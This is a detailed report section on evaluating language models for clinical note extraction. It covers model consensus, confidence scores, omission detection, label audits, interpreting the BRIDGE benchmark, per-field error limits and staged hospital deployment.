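### Asking several models

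Different models should make more varied mistakes than repeated runs of one model. Poser and colleagues sent each report to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Pro and o3-mini, and accepted an answer if at least two of the three agreed. The test covered 540 values (30 reports with 18 fields each). The individual models differed from the reference on 58, 60 and 52 values, while the consensus differed on 36 (6.7%). The models failed to reach a majority on only three values, which the team excluded rather than counting them as errors.

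The improvement is smaller than it would be if the models made mistakes independently. Each was wrong on about 10.5% of values. If p is that rate, the chance that at least two of three independent models are wrong is:

3p² − 2p³ = 3 × 0.105² − 2 × 0.105³ ≈ 0.031

That would be about 17 values, even if two wrong models always gave the same wrong answer. The actual number was 36, so the models tended to get the same values wrong. The largest groups were previous multiple sclerosis drugs (7), walking aids (6) and walking distance (5). For walking aids, models had trouble telling "no aid" from "not mentioned".

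The team reviewed all 36 of these shared errors and judged that only eight, or 1.48% of all values, were wrong in content. The others were mostly small differences or defensible readings of an ambiguous report. Neurologists had 22 differences, 11 of them real errors, for a rate of about 2%. The two rates are not significantly different. These results are probably too favorable to the models, because the team tuned the prompt on the same 30 reports it used for scoring and allowed dates to be off by a month. The team did not review the individual models' differences in the same way, so the study does not show how many real errors the consensus prevented.

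Shared mistakes also appear in larger samples. In *Beyond human gold standards*, several models classified 1,020 research abstracts by whether they described a drug trial. In 88 cases, at least four models gave a different answer from the human label. On review, the researchers changed 38 of those labels and kept the other 50, so the models were wrong more often than right in these cases. When models agree on an answer that differs from the label, a team should review the label before changing it.

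### Whether the model's confidence helps

It would save a lot of work if a model's confidence showed which fields were wrong. Two common ways to measure confidence are to use the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote and to ask the model to rate its own certainty.

Neither token probabilities nor models' own confidence ratings work well enough to replace other checks. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) tested both on invoices with 55 fields, where leading models got 26% of fields wrong. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.705 and the models' own ratings 0.692, where guessing would score 0.5. The researchers point out that a model can copy a badly scanned number with high confidence because it cannot detect that the scan was wrong. The same problem occurs when a note contains an outdated sentence.

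Averaging token probabilities over a long medical term can also hide uncertainty. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity", which the model generated as five tokens. The first token, "Ant", had a very low probability, but the rest were easy to predict after it, so the average was 0.754 and the diagnosis looked fairly certain. Using the lowest probability instead would have shown the uncertainty in this case.

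Confidence scores work less well on clinical text than on invoices. In *Reverse Probing* (2026), several standard scores did no better than chance at finding unsupported words in clinical summaries. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, models answered questions about radiology reports, and the correlation between their stated confidence and their accuracy was never above 0.124. Grok's stated confidence was 10 out of 10 on 69% of its answers, so a threshold on that score would be of little use for finding the wrong ones.

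None of these experiments measured confidence on fields extracted from ordinary clinical notes, so a team could reasonably test it on its own labeled data. Low confidence may still help to decide which fields to review first, but high confidence is not a good reason to skip review.

### Finding what the model left out

Most of the checks so far start from a value the model returned, so they cannot detect one it left out. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who commented on AI summaries of patient charts reported missing information more often than invented information, and they could report only the omissions they noticed.

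Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found that a second model used as a reviewer detects omissions little better than chance. They started with notes based on consultation transcripts and made 500 flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. A model then scored the flawed note and the complete one against the transcript. Across eight versions of the reviewing prompt, the model gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when it contained an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. A model from a different family showed the same pattern.

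The researchers suggest that asking "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to look for. They got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. With a separate call for each step, this method flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. Combining the steps in one call raised those rates to 36.9% and 6.2%, but the same prompt performed close to chance with reasoning turned off. Both versions missed most of the notes with omissions.

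Teams can apply the same approach to extraction. One call lists every drug, problem and measurement in the note, and software or a second call checks whether each is in the extracted record. A search for known drug names is easy to add. For a form with fixed fields, wherever the model answered "not documented", the team can search the note for relevant words, such as "smoker" or "pack-years" for smoking. These methods will fail if both calls overlook the same sentence.

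Combining several models' findings also helps less with omissions than with other errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all deletions.

People miss many omissions too. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), clinicians comparing AI summaries with the original text found 50.4% of the omissions on their own. When software highlighted sentences that the summary had probably left out, the clinicians found 60.3% themselves, and the total including the highlights was 79.0%. The reviews took no longer. The study was preliminary and included 75 reviews.

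It is unclear whether people find omissions harder to spot than false entries. In an experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of the planted factual errors. The way a review is set up probably matters, because a reviewer who checks each extracted value against its quotation may never read the part of the note that the model skipped.

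Highlighting can also leave reviewers with a lot to read. Bedi and colleagues set their thresholds on labeled documents so that, on average, highlighting would miss no more than 15% of a document's omissions. For summaries of hospital stays, this meant highlighting 62% of the source sentences, which is not much less work than reading everything. For conversations between doctors and patients, it was 29%.

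Reviewers also disagree about which omissions matter. Two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions that the software in *OmitEHR* (2026) flagged in 25 hospital summaries. At least one clinician judged 56% of them important, but both did so for only 28%. This is easier to settle in extraction, because the form specifies which facts to record.

### What a human reviewer should see

In a full review, a clinician reads the whole note, fills in the fields and then compares the answers with the model's. In a faster review, the clinician starts from the model's answers and checks the note for evidence of each. This works well for finding false entries, but it misses omissions and makes it easy to accept an answer that is plausible but wrong. A sensible compromise is to check every flagged value and read a random sample of notes in full, without seeing the model's answers.

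Handing the faster review to a model is risky. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers deliberately swapped two columns and some rows in a table of data from research documents, which put 40 correct-looking entries in the wrong place. When asked to check the table, the model approved all 40 and cited page numbers in support. Source matching would probably have missed these errors too, because each entry was a real value in the wrong field.

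### When the model and the label disagree

Some apparent model errors are mistakes in the reference labels. In the prostate study, a medical physicist checked the data that staff had entered for the ten test patients during routine work and corrected about 7.5% of the values. An error-free extraction would have scored only about 92.5% against the uncorrected data.

When a staff label is wrong, the model's answer can be wrong too. Nachbar and colleagues examined 24 patients in the development data for whom staff had left a date blank and the model had supplied one. The date was for an assessment of how well the patient managed everyday activities. For 23 of the 24, the notes contained a date that staff had missed, but by the study's own list, the model's date was correct for only 14.

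In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026) found more label errors with a stronger model. GPT-5.2 read 100 notes and marked each of 17 kinds of symptom as present or absent. It reported 83 symptoms that were not in the reference labels, and on review 45 were probably real. The others included symptoms ruled out in the note, past symptoms recorded as current, and symptoms the model had inferred from a drug. The team did not review the 22 symptoms GPT-5.2 had missed, because the model had given no evidence for them. The team also left the original scores unchanged, so the published precision is probably too low.

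Reviewers who know which answer came from the model may be too quick to accept or reject it. They can avoid this with a blinded audit:

1. Collect every field where any of the tested models disagrees with the label, and add a random sample of fields where they all agree with it.
2. Give two clinicians the full note and the field's definition, but not the label or any model's answer. Each answers separately and marks the supporting passage. They can also answer that the note does not settle the question.
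3. If they differ, a third clinician, who had no part in creating the labels, reads the note and decides.
4. Record the cause of each correction, such as an overlooked sentence, a typing error or an unclear definition.
5. Fix the new labels, then rescore every model on them from its saved output.

Several studies have used parts of this procedure. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, two gum specialists who had not seen the models' answers classified each case and discussed their differences. A third specialist decided the seven cases they could not resolve, but for privacy reasons saw only summaries. Giving the third reviewer the same records as the first two is better. In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, the senior hematologist saw both annotators' answers and evidence,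 and could choose either answer or give a different one. Seeing the evidence makes the decision faster but may discourage a fresh reading of the record.

By contrast, the physicians in the lung study resolved their disagreements in a meeting. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that seniority or group pressure may have influenced some of the agreed answers.

Recording the causes matters because new labels will not fix an unclear definition. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, reviewers corrected about a third of the "data sharing" labels they audited, mostly because people had understood the term differently. When people understand a term differently, the team has to rewrite the definition, relabel all the notes for that field and rerun the models with the new wording.

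The random sample in the first step prevents a bias in the models' favor. An audit that covers only disagreements misses fields where the model and the label are both wrong, so it can raise a model's score but not lower it. Suppose a model matches the labels on 900 of 1,000 fields, and an audit of the other 100 finds that the model was right on 30. Its accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. Now suppose the model and the label are both wrong in 2% of a random sample of the matching fields, which implies about 18 such errors among the 900. The best estimate of accuracy is then (900 − 18 + 30) / 1,000, or 91.2%.

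The choice of which disagreements to review can also favor one model over another. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* corrected five labels in a test of screening research papers and properly scored all the models against the corrected labels. But its reviewers checked only labels that Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 had contradicted in all ten runs. If another model was right about a different faulty label, it was still marked wrong.

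## Reading a published benchmark

A hospital cannot test every language model on its own notes, but published benchmarks can help it choose a few to test. BRIDGE is a good one to work through because it is large and because Wu and colleagues describe their methods in detail.

### What BRIDGE measures

BRIDGE has 138,472 test samples across 87 tasks. Of these tasks, 68 come from health-record notes and clinical case reports, and 19 come from online consultations between patients and doctors. English has 35 tasks, Chinese 16 and Spanish 14, and the other six languages have three to five each.

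The main score is accuracy when the answer is a label, F1 when the model has to extract items, and ROUGE for written answers and summaries. ROUGE measures how many words and word sequences the model's text shares with a reference text. A model's overall score is the plain average over all 87 tasks.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest overall score without examples, at 44.8, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest with five examples, at 55.5. These averages hide very large differences between types of task. The table gives the best score any model reached on each type of task without examples.

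| Type of task | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one statement follows from another | 87.6 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Classification | 70.9 | gpt-oss-120b |
| Entity extraction | 49.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Judging how similar two texts are | 48.5 | HuatuoGPT-o1 72B |
| Summarization | 34.7 | Gemma 2 27B |
| Event extraction | 31.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Answering questions in free text | 18.4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
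| Coding | 9.9 | DeepSeek-R1 |

Five examples helped a lot with extraction, but coding scores stayed at around 15.

### Why 44.8 is not a percentage

*Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the BRIDGE study in 2026. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind much of the work, announced it in *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, which contrasts the best model's score of up to 92 on medical exams with "only 44.8% on BRIDGE". Medical Economics (2026), a trade magazine, interpreted the same two scores as a sign of limited practical language understanding.

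The numbers come from different models. In the paper by Wu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on the exam questions and 44.2 on BRIDGE, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.8 on BRIDGE. Mixing up the models makes little difference, but the percent sign is seriously misleading. It suggests that the model did 44.8% of some body of clinical work correctly, which an average of accuracy, F1 and ROUGE cannot show.

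Unlike accuracy, which is the share of correct answers, ROUGE measures how closely a summary's wording matches a reference. A good summary in different words can therefore score low, and a summary that drops the word "no" can score high. The team's public leaderboard, Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital's *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025), gives each model's score on every task. For summarizing a hospital stay, for example, Meditron 7B, which comes last overall with 9.5, scored 16.53, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Flash at 16.45.

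Ten of the 87 tasks use ROUGE, and GPT-4o averaged about 25 on them. A model that did no better on those ten but got a perfect 100 on the other 77 would have an overall score of:

(77 × 100 + 10 × 25) / 87 ≈ 91

ROUGE makes the top of the scale unattainable, but it accounts for only a small part of the gap between 45 and 100. Extraction and coding account for much more of it.

A few tasks also require predicting something rather than reading it from the note, such as whether a patient will die in the hospital or how long the stay will last. A model could interpret the whole note correctly and still get these predictions wrong.

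The ranking depends on how the average weights the tasks. When Wu and colleagues average over the eight task types instead of the 87 tasks, GPT-4o comes first with 42.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ties for fourth with 40.5. Gemini was better at both kinds of extraction but scored 17.7 points lower at judging how similar two texts are. A hospital that wants to fill in a drug list doesn't need to judge text similarity, so Gemini is probably the better model for it despite its lower rank.

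### Are the notes like the hospital's own?

BRIDGE uses text from real care, which makes it more relevant than exam questions. But authors usually tidy up case reports before publication, and patients messaging a doctor online write very differently from ward nurses. Several of the English tasks come from research competitions held between 2006 and 2018, so they may not reflect current templates or the amount of copied text in today's records.

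Scores by medical specialty depend on the types of task as well as the specialty. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76.0 in neurology, while the best score in oncology was 22.5. The oncology tasks include assigning tumor codes to Spanish texts, and coding is hard for these models in any specialty. By contrast, leading models answer a yes-or-no question about acute stroke on a brain scan correctly about 96% of the time. These averages therefore don't show that models cannot read oncology notes.

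Comparing languages has the same problem, with one exception. BRIDGE includes a set of English sentence pairs and a full Russian translation of it. All 95 models scored higher in English, but the gap was small for the leading models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 85.3 in English and 83.1 in Russian. Part of the gap could come from the translation itself.

### Which models and prompts did the team test?

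Companies update models under the same name, so the name alone doesn't identify a model. Wu and colleagues give exact versions, such as the GPT-4o of August 2024, and state whether Qwen3's thinking mode was on or off. Only five of their 95 models are commercial. The team had to run every model in systems that comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and could not include some models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

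The team used one untuned prompt per task. This treats all the models alike, but it probably underestimates what a hospital could achieve after revising its prompt over several rounds, as the physician in the lung study did.

The published margins of error also look more reassuring than they should. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 44.8 runs from 44.1 to 45.6, but the team calculated it by repeatedly resampling the results, so it does not cover the effect of rewording the prompts or choosing five different examples. The eCream Project's *ECREAM-LLM Leaderboard*, which covers emergency and acute care in six languages, partly addresses this by running every task with several prompts.

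### Unreadable answers, labels and human performance

About 99% of the leading models' answers in BRIDGE were readable, so its rule for unreadable answers hardly affects their overall scores and cannot explain why they are so low. The rule has a much larger effect on small models with many unreadable answers.

Experts wrote some of BRIDGE's reference labels, and the creators of the original datasets derived others from structured hospital data. A derived label can be true of the patient but unsupported by the note. For example, if a billing record lists diabetes and the note never mentions it, a model that reads the note correctly will lose a point. Wu and colleagues kept all the labels unchanged to allow comparison with earlier work and because relabeling so much text would have been impractical.

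BRIDGE has no human baseline, and the team lists one as future work. Without it, readers can't tell how far a score of 55.5 is from what a careful clinician would get with the same instructions. In the lung study, physicians scored 96.2%, so a model's 97.5% was clearly a good result. A model's score of 50 on a BRIDGE task would be respectable if ambiguous definitions held clinicians to 60, but poor if clinicians would score 95.

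### Could the models have seen the test data?

Some of BRIDGE's datasets have been public for years, so they may be in the internet text that models train on. A model that had memorized the answers would get a high score without extracting them from the clinical text.

To check whether the models had seen the test texts in training, the team cut each text after its first 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 tokens and had the model generate the next five tokens each time. The team counted a text as potentially leaked if the output matched the original exactly at three or more of the five cuts. Most tasks did not appear to have been in the models' training data.

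This check finds texts that a model can reproduce word for word, but a model may have learned from a dataset without being able to do this. The check covers only the first 35 tokens and does not test whether the model has seen the labels. It could also wrongly flag a text if many notes open with the same standard heading.

The risk is greater for newer models because the team now publishes the test inputs for BRIDGE's fully open datasets so that others can run them. It withholds its own answer files, except for the five worked examples, but the original datasets may still be available with their labels. Datasets that require an application for access carry less risk, but still some.

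### What has changed since the paper

The leaderboard from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital had grown to 107 models by April 2026. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B now has the highest score without examples, 46.7. With five examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro is still first at 55.5, and Gemma 4 31B is second at 54.9.

Most of that last gap comes from a single task, finding names and other identifying details in Spanish clinical texts. When given examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 95.3 on this task and Gemma scored 47.5. Most other leading models scored above 90, so something unusual probably happened with Gemma. If Gemma had matched Gemini on this task, its overall score would have been 55.4.

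The newest commercial model named in the leaderboard's overview is Gemini 2.5 Flash, from May 2025. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is even older, ranks first. This shows that few newer commercial models have been tested, and a hospital should not read the ranking as a recommendation.

### What other benchmarks add

MedHELM, from Stanford, has a broader scope. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* compares judging a medical model by exams alone to judging a driver by a written test on traffic rules. MedHELM starts from a list of medical tasks that clinicians have checked, according to the 2026 abstract on Stanford Health Care's website. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, the June 2025 version had 35 tasks, 12 of which used health records, and evaluated nine models. The rest of its material included exam questions and research literature. It was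 English-only and did not test prompts with examples. MedHELM is therefore more useful for choosing a general medical assistant than an extraction model.

ClinBench, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, is narrower and closer to the subject of this report. It compares 11 models on clinical extraction and validates their output against a schema. For a hospital that plans to use schemas, this is more realistic than BRIDGE's text templates. A November 2025 study tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on pathology and radiology reports in several languages. It is relevant to a hospital that has to keep such reports on its own computers, but these reports are only part of a patient's record.

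LLMStructBench, the test on synthetic office emails described earlier, contains no clinical text, so it cannot test whether a model correctly interprets "Denies chest pain". Its document score is useful because it rates entire answers. GPT-4o's was only 0.52, despite an F1 of 0.96.

### Which findings depend on the models

Most of these results are for models that newer ones have replaced, and some of the findings, most obviously the names at the top of the ranking, will go out of date with them. Gemma 3 27B scored 39.9 without examples, and its successor, Gemma 4 31B, scores 46.7. Gemma 4 also scores higher than DeepSeek-R1, which has about 20 times as many parameters. BRIDGE's finding that larger models do better holds within a family of models from the same period, but it is a poor guide to choosing between an old large model and a new small one.

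The weak results of medical models may not hold for newer ones. Wu and colleagues attribute these results partly to the outdated general models that the medical models were built on. MedGemma 27B, which has a more recent base, scored slightly higher than the general Gemma 3 27B (40.8 against 39.9), although the difference could be due to chance. The drop in scores with chain-of-thought prompts also depends on the model, as the results for reasoning models show.

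Coding is harder to judge. Gemma 4 31B still scored 0 on one tumor-coding task without examples and 0.7 with them. Newer models may know the code systems better, or these tasks may require conventions that no model could guess from the prompt.

Other findings concern the measurement, and readers will need them to interpret the score of any model, even a better one. Changing the scoring weights can change the ranking. Scores are low when several details must all match exactly. Labels contain errors, and a prompt without examples leaves out some of the annotators' conventions.

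### A low score from a model that can read

It would be a mistake to conclude from a low strict score that a model cannot read clinical notes. The leaderboard's results for Gemini 1.5 Pro show why:

| Task | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Acute stroke on a brain scan, yes or no | 95.8 | 96.3 |
| Drugs and their doses | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| Identifying details in Spanish texts | 34.1 | 95.3 |
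| Drugs with every detail, from discharge summaries | 7.6 | 44.4 |

The five examples must have shown the model something about the expected answer, such as which label to use or how much text to include, because five are too few to teach it to recognize a name or an address in Spanish. GPT-4o improved similarly, from 33.5 to 92.4, as did DeepSeek-R1, from 29.6 to 88.7. Since such different models all start at around a third and end near 90, the prompt without examples most likely omits a convention. Someone who saw only the scores without examples would have rejected all three models for a task they can do well.

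The score of 7.6 is also low because each entry in that task has seven parts, from the drug and its dosage to whether the drug appeared in a list. If an entry counts only when all seven match, a model that gets each part right 70% of the time, independently of the others, will get 0.7⁷, or about 8%, of the entries right. At 89% per part, it will get 44%. A moderate improvement on each part could therefore raise a model's score from 7.6 to 44.4. The benchmark is right to count an entry with a wrong dose as a failure, but a wrong guess about whether the drug was in a list matters much less.

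### A high score that hides an unsafe field

A model with a high average score may still have fields that are unsafe to automate. For example, if a model has 99% accuracy on each of 19 fields in a form and only 19% on the twentieth, drug allergies, its average is still 95%.

In BRIDGE, Gemma 4 31B identified the area of the body in one set of Spanish radiology reports with 95.1% accuracy, but scored 1.2 when assigning detailed ICD-10 codes to the same reports. A reader who saw only the first result might reasonably think the model had mastered these reports.

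Even a high accuracy score on the right field can mislead, because accuracy does not distinguish false positives from false negatives. Suppose 3% of a hospital's brain scans show an acute stroke. A program that always answered "no" would miss every stroke but still be right 97% of the time, about as often as the best models on BRIDGE's stroke task. The hospital needs precision and recall for that field, measured on scans with a stroke rate similar to its own.

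### Making a shortlist

Wu and colleagues write that BRIDGE scores "do not fully equate to LLM performance on specific clinical applications" and recommend the benchmark as a starting point for selecting and filtering models. The leaderboard has filters for this purpose.

Suppose a hospital wants to extract drugs from English discharge summaries and plans to put examples in its prompt. The overall ranking is much less relevant than the task that matches the job. These are the scores with five examples:

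| Model | Overall rank | Overall score | Drugs with every detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 55.5 | 44.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 | 54.9 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 53.4 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 53.3 | 40.9 |
| Mistral Large (2411) | 12 | 50.7 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 50.5 | 33.3 |

If the hospital can use only open models, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 70B belong on its list even though Gemma ranks far above them overall. Gemma should stay on the list too, because a different set of five examples could change these scores considerably. Results on a related task, such as BRIDGE's other medication datasets, would help show whether the pattern is real.

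The hospital should then remove models it cannot run or that its privacy rules exclude, and check the valid-output rate of any small model that remains. It should also add current models that the leaderboard lacks, especially successors to models that did well. Since the added models have no BRIDGE scores, the hospital will have to compare them with the older candidates on its own notes.

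## Testing on local records and deciding on deployment

A hospital with a shortlist of models still has to decide how accurate a model must be, which depends on how it will be used. A researcher counting cases in a registry can tolerate scattered errors, and a billing coder can reject a bad suggestion before the hospital sends the bill. But if the system writes directly to the allergy field of a patient's chart, a doctor may prescribe from a wrong entry without reading the note.

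Even within a registry, the same errors can be harmless or serious depending on how the data are used. Suppose 5% of patients have a certain disease, and a model finds 90% of them but also flags 1% of the patients who don't have it. The registry will list 4.5% + 0.95% = 5.45% of patients as having the disease, which is close to the true 5% because the false entries roughly offset the missed cases. However, about one in six of the listed patients would not have the disease. That might be good enough for estimating how common the disease is, but not for deciding whom to invite to a drug trial.

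### Setting a limit for each field

Each field needs its own limits, one for false entries and one for omissions. Clinicians first decide how many uncaught errors of each kind they could accept in, say, 10,000 records, given the harm that each could do. The team then estimates what share of errors someone would catch before they caused harm. The number of errors the model may make is:

permitted errors = acceptable uncaught errors / (1 − share caught)

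The numbers in this table are invented, but they show how much the limits can differ.

| Field and use | Type of error | Acceptable uncaught errors per 10,000 records | Share caught | Permitted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking status in a research registry | false entry | 200 | 0% | 200 |
| Smoking status in a research registry | omission | 200 | 0% | 200 |
| Suggested billing code | false entry | 50 | 90% | 500 |
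| Suggested billing code | omission | 100 | 50% | 200 |
| Serious drug allergy written to the chart | false entry | 20 | 50% | 40 |
| Serious drug allergy written to the chart | omission | 1 | 80% | 5 |

The allergy limits are unequal because a missed allergy can kill a patient, while a false one usually leads to a less suitable drug. If 5% of patients have a serious allergy, or 500 in 10,000, the model can miss at most five, so its recall must be at least 99%. It can wrongly record one for at most 40 of the other 9,500 patients, or about 0.4%.

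The 80% catch rate depends on nurses asking patients about allergies on admission and noticing most of the missing ones. If they caught only 30%, the model could miss only 1 / 0.7 = 1.4 allergies, and its recall would have to be 99.7%. A rate of 30% is plausible, since the physicians checking AI-drafted messages in the experiment described earlier caught only a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. A hospital can measure its own catch rate by planting known errors in a test copy of some records and counting how many its staff notice.

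### What an accuracy figure can hide

If a model extracts 20 fields per record with 98% accuracy per field, and its errors are independent, the share of fully correct records is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. In practice, errors tend to cluster in difficult notes, which raises that share. At the same per-field accuracy, the share could range from 60%, if no record had more than one error, to 98%, if every field was wrong in the records with errors. A team should therefore count the fully correct records directly.

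Rare findings make accuracy misleading here, as they did for strokes on brain scans. If 5% of patients have a serious allergy, a program that always answers "none" is 95% accurate but misses every serious allergy.

A test that finds no errors also leaves some doubt about the system's true error rate. If that rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 randomly chosen cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A team that finds no errors in 300 such cases can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. When a test finds no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives this upper limit approximately.

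| Cases checked, with no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Validation samples are often small. *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, which compared a model with physicians on breast cancer records from five hospitals, used 50 stratified random samples for validation. Even with no errors in 50 samples, the true error rate could plausibly be one in 17.

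The problem is worse for rare findings. A random sample of 300 records would include only about 15 patients with a serious allergy. Even if the model found all 15, it could still be missing up to 18% of serious allergies. To support a claim of at least 99% recall, the team needs about 300 patients with serious allergies and no misses, which would take about 6,000 randomly chosen records.

It takes less work to add patients whose allergies are known from another source, such as visits to an allergy clinic. Searching the notes for the word "allergy" would be easier still, but it would leave out unusual descriptions, which the model is also likely to miss. The added patients make allergies look more common than they are, which inflates precision, so the team should measure precision on the random sample alone.

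### Building a locked test set

A test set is *locked* when nobody uses it to write or revise the prompt. The team has to divide the data into development and test sets by patient, because notes about one person repeat each other. In *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) recommend that no patient appear in both sets.

Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, followed this approach at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They developed their prompts on 150 patients and kept 38 others for testing. When choosing those 38, they left out the longest and shortest fifths of records, partly so that they could compare review times fairly. A hospital deciding on deployment should include its longest and shortest records in the test, because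 the live system will have to process them.

The quality of the reference labels limits what the test can show. At Mount Sinai, one experienced clinician wrote the labels, and two other reviewers who independently read the same patient's records agreed on only 70% of values. A hospital should have at least two people label each record and resolve their disagreements before it holds a model to a 99% threshold.

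The team should then break down the results by site, language, type of note and patient group, because a model can do well on average and still fail on one group. Suppose a model is right on 98% of 900 English notes and 88% of 100 Spanish ones. Its overall accuracy is 97%, but its error rate is six times as high on the Spanish notes. Small groups need extra labeled notes, because a model that makes no errors on 30 notes from one clinic could still have a true error rate of nearly 10%.

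### Testing the whole pipeline

The software around the model exports the notes, splits long ones, reads the output, retries failed calls and writes to the database, and any of these steps can introduce an error. At Mount Sinai, where the median patient had about 270 notes, the model read them in separate chunks, and fixed rules then merged the answers. In such a system, the record could be wrong even if the model read every note correctly, for example if a merging rule kept an old smoking status instead of a new one. The team therefore has to compare the labels with the values that reach the database.

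Yang and colleagues suggest testing whether output is readable and stable before asking clinicians to judge its content, because clinicians' time is expensive. That test should use the live system's settings, including its token limit, and should include deliberate failures. The team can send a blank note, a very long note and a badly scanned letter. It can also cut off a response halfway and disconnect the model during a run. After each failure, the team can check what the database contains.

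A system must never record a failed extraction as "absent". This can easily happen if one program treats unreadable output as an empty list and another displays that list as "no allergies". Without schema enforcement, a fifth of Mistral's calls in the Taiwanese study still failed after a retry. Those two programs would have turned each of these failures into an unsupported "no allergies".

The database therefore needs a status for each extraction as well as a value:

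| What happened | Status | Value | What a clinician sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The note states that the patient has no drug allergies | complete | absent, with a quotation | No known drug allergies, with the date of the note |
| The note doesn't mention allergies | complete | not documented | Allergies not documented |
| The output is unreadable after all retries | failed | none | Extraction failed, read the note |
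| The system hasn't processed the note yet | pending | none | Not yet processed |

A failed run must not overwrite a value already in the chart. The failed record should go to a queue that a named person checks. Researchers who use the database should report failed records separately, because counting them as patients without the disease would make the disease look rarer than it is.

### Running the system silently

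In a *silent run*, also called shadow mode, the system processes live records but its output doesn't enter the chart or influence care. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends a silent run because old data may not reflect the current mix of patients and working practices. The guide also recommends checking for differences between patient groups and testing the system on unusual inputs before anyone uses the results.

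*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month test in 2024 at a children's hospital, using a model that predicted how long heart patients would stay. The model made a prediction for each of 1,052 admissions, and the software stored these where clinicians could not see them. The team then calculated the results month by month.

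That model was easier to check than an extraction system, because the correct answer became available when each child went home. No later event reveals whether an extraction was correct, so clinicians have to label a random sample of the notes during the silent run. The hospital can also compare the output with fields that staff already fill in, such as the allergy list. A mismatch could mean that either one is wrong, but it shows reviewers which records to check.

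The silent run may also reveal practical problems that an exported test set cannot. For example, the system might read a draft that the doctor later corrects, or miss notes that arrive as scanned pages.

### Limited use and human review

If the results stay within the limits, the hospital can start using the system in one clinic, with a person confirming each value. The chart should mark unconfirmed values and show the passage each came from. The database should record which version of the system produced each value, so that the hospital can find and remove all the values from a version that turns out to be faulty.

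Neuse and colleagues tested this kind of review with two residents, a specialist in training and a medical student. Each read ten patients' charts in the usual way and checked MedGemma 27B's suggestions for ten other patients. The screen showed the notes that supported each suggestion.

| | Manual review | Review of the model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Values matching the reference | 142 of 207 (68%) | 185 of 207 (89%) |
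| Median time per patient | 9.4 minutes | 3.6 minutes |

The largest improvements were in fields that required searching many notes, where a tired reader can easily stop too soon. The typical time saved was about five minutes per patient, which would total roughly 150 hours for the hospital's database of 1,716 patients.

The experiment is good evidence that suggestions can help people who would otherwise search hundreds of notes. It is much weaker evidence of how well people catch a model's mistakes, because Neuse and colleagues did not report how many wrong suggestions the reviewers corrected. When the model missed a value, the screen showed nothing for the reviewer to correct. In a separate test on 12 fields, the model returned no values for three of them and averaged about 92% accuracy on the other nine. The comparison also left out fields with fewer than four recorded values, some of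 which could be clinically important.

Wrong suggestions can make reviewers perform worse than they would without help. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
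|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Checking a dose against a sentence requires less judgement than rating a mammogram, so reviewers of extracted values may do better, especially if they see a quotation from the record. But a hospital should not assume that reviewers will catch 80% or 90% of errors. They may become more likely to miss an error as the system improves, because after seeing hundreds of correct values they have less reason to keep checking.

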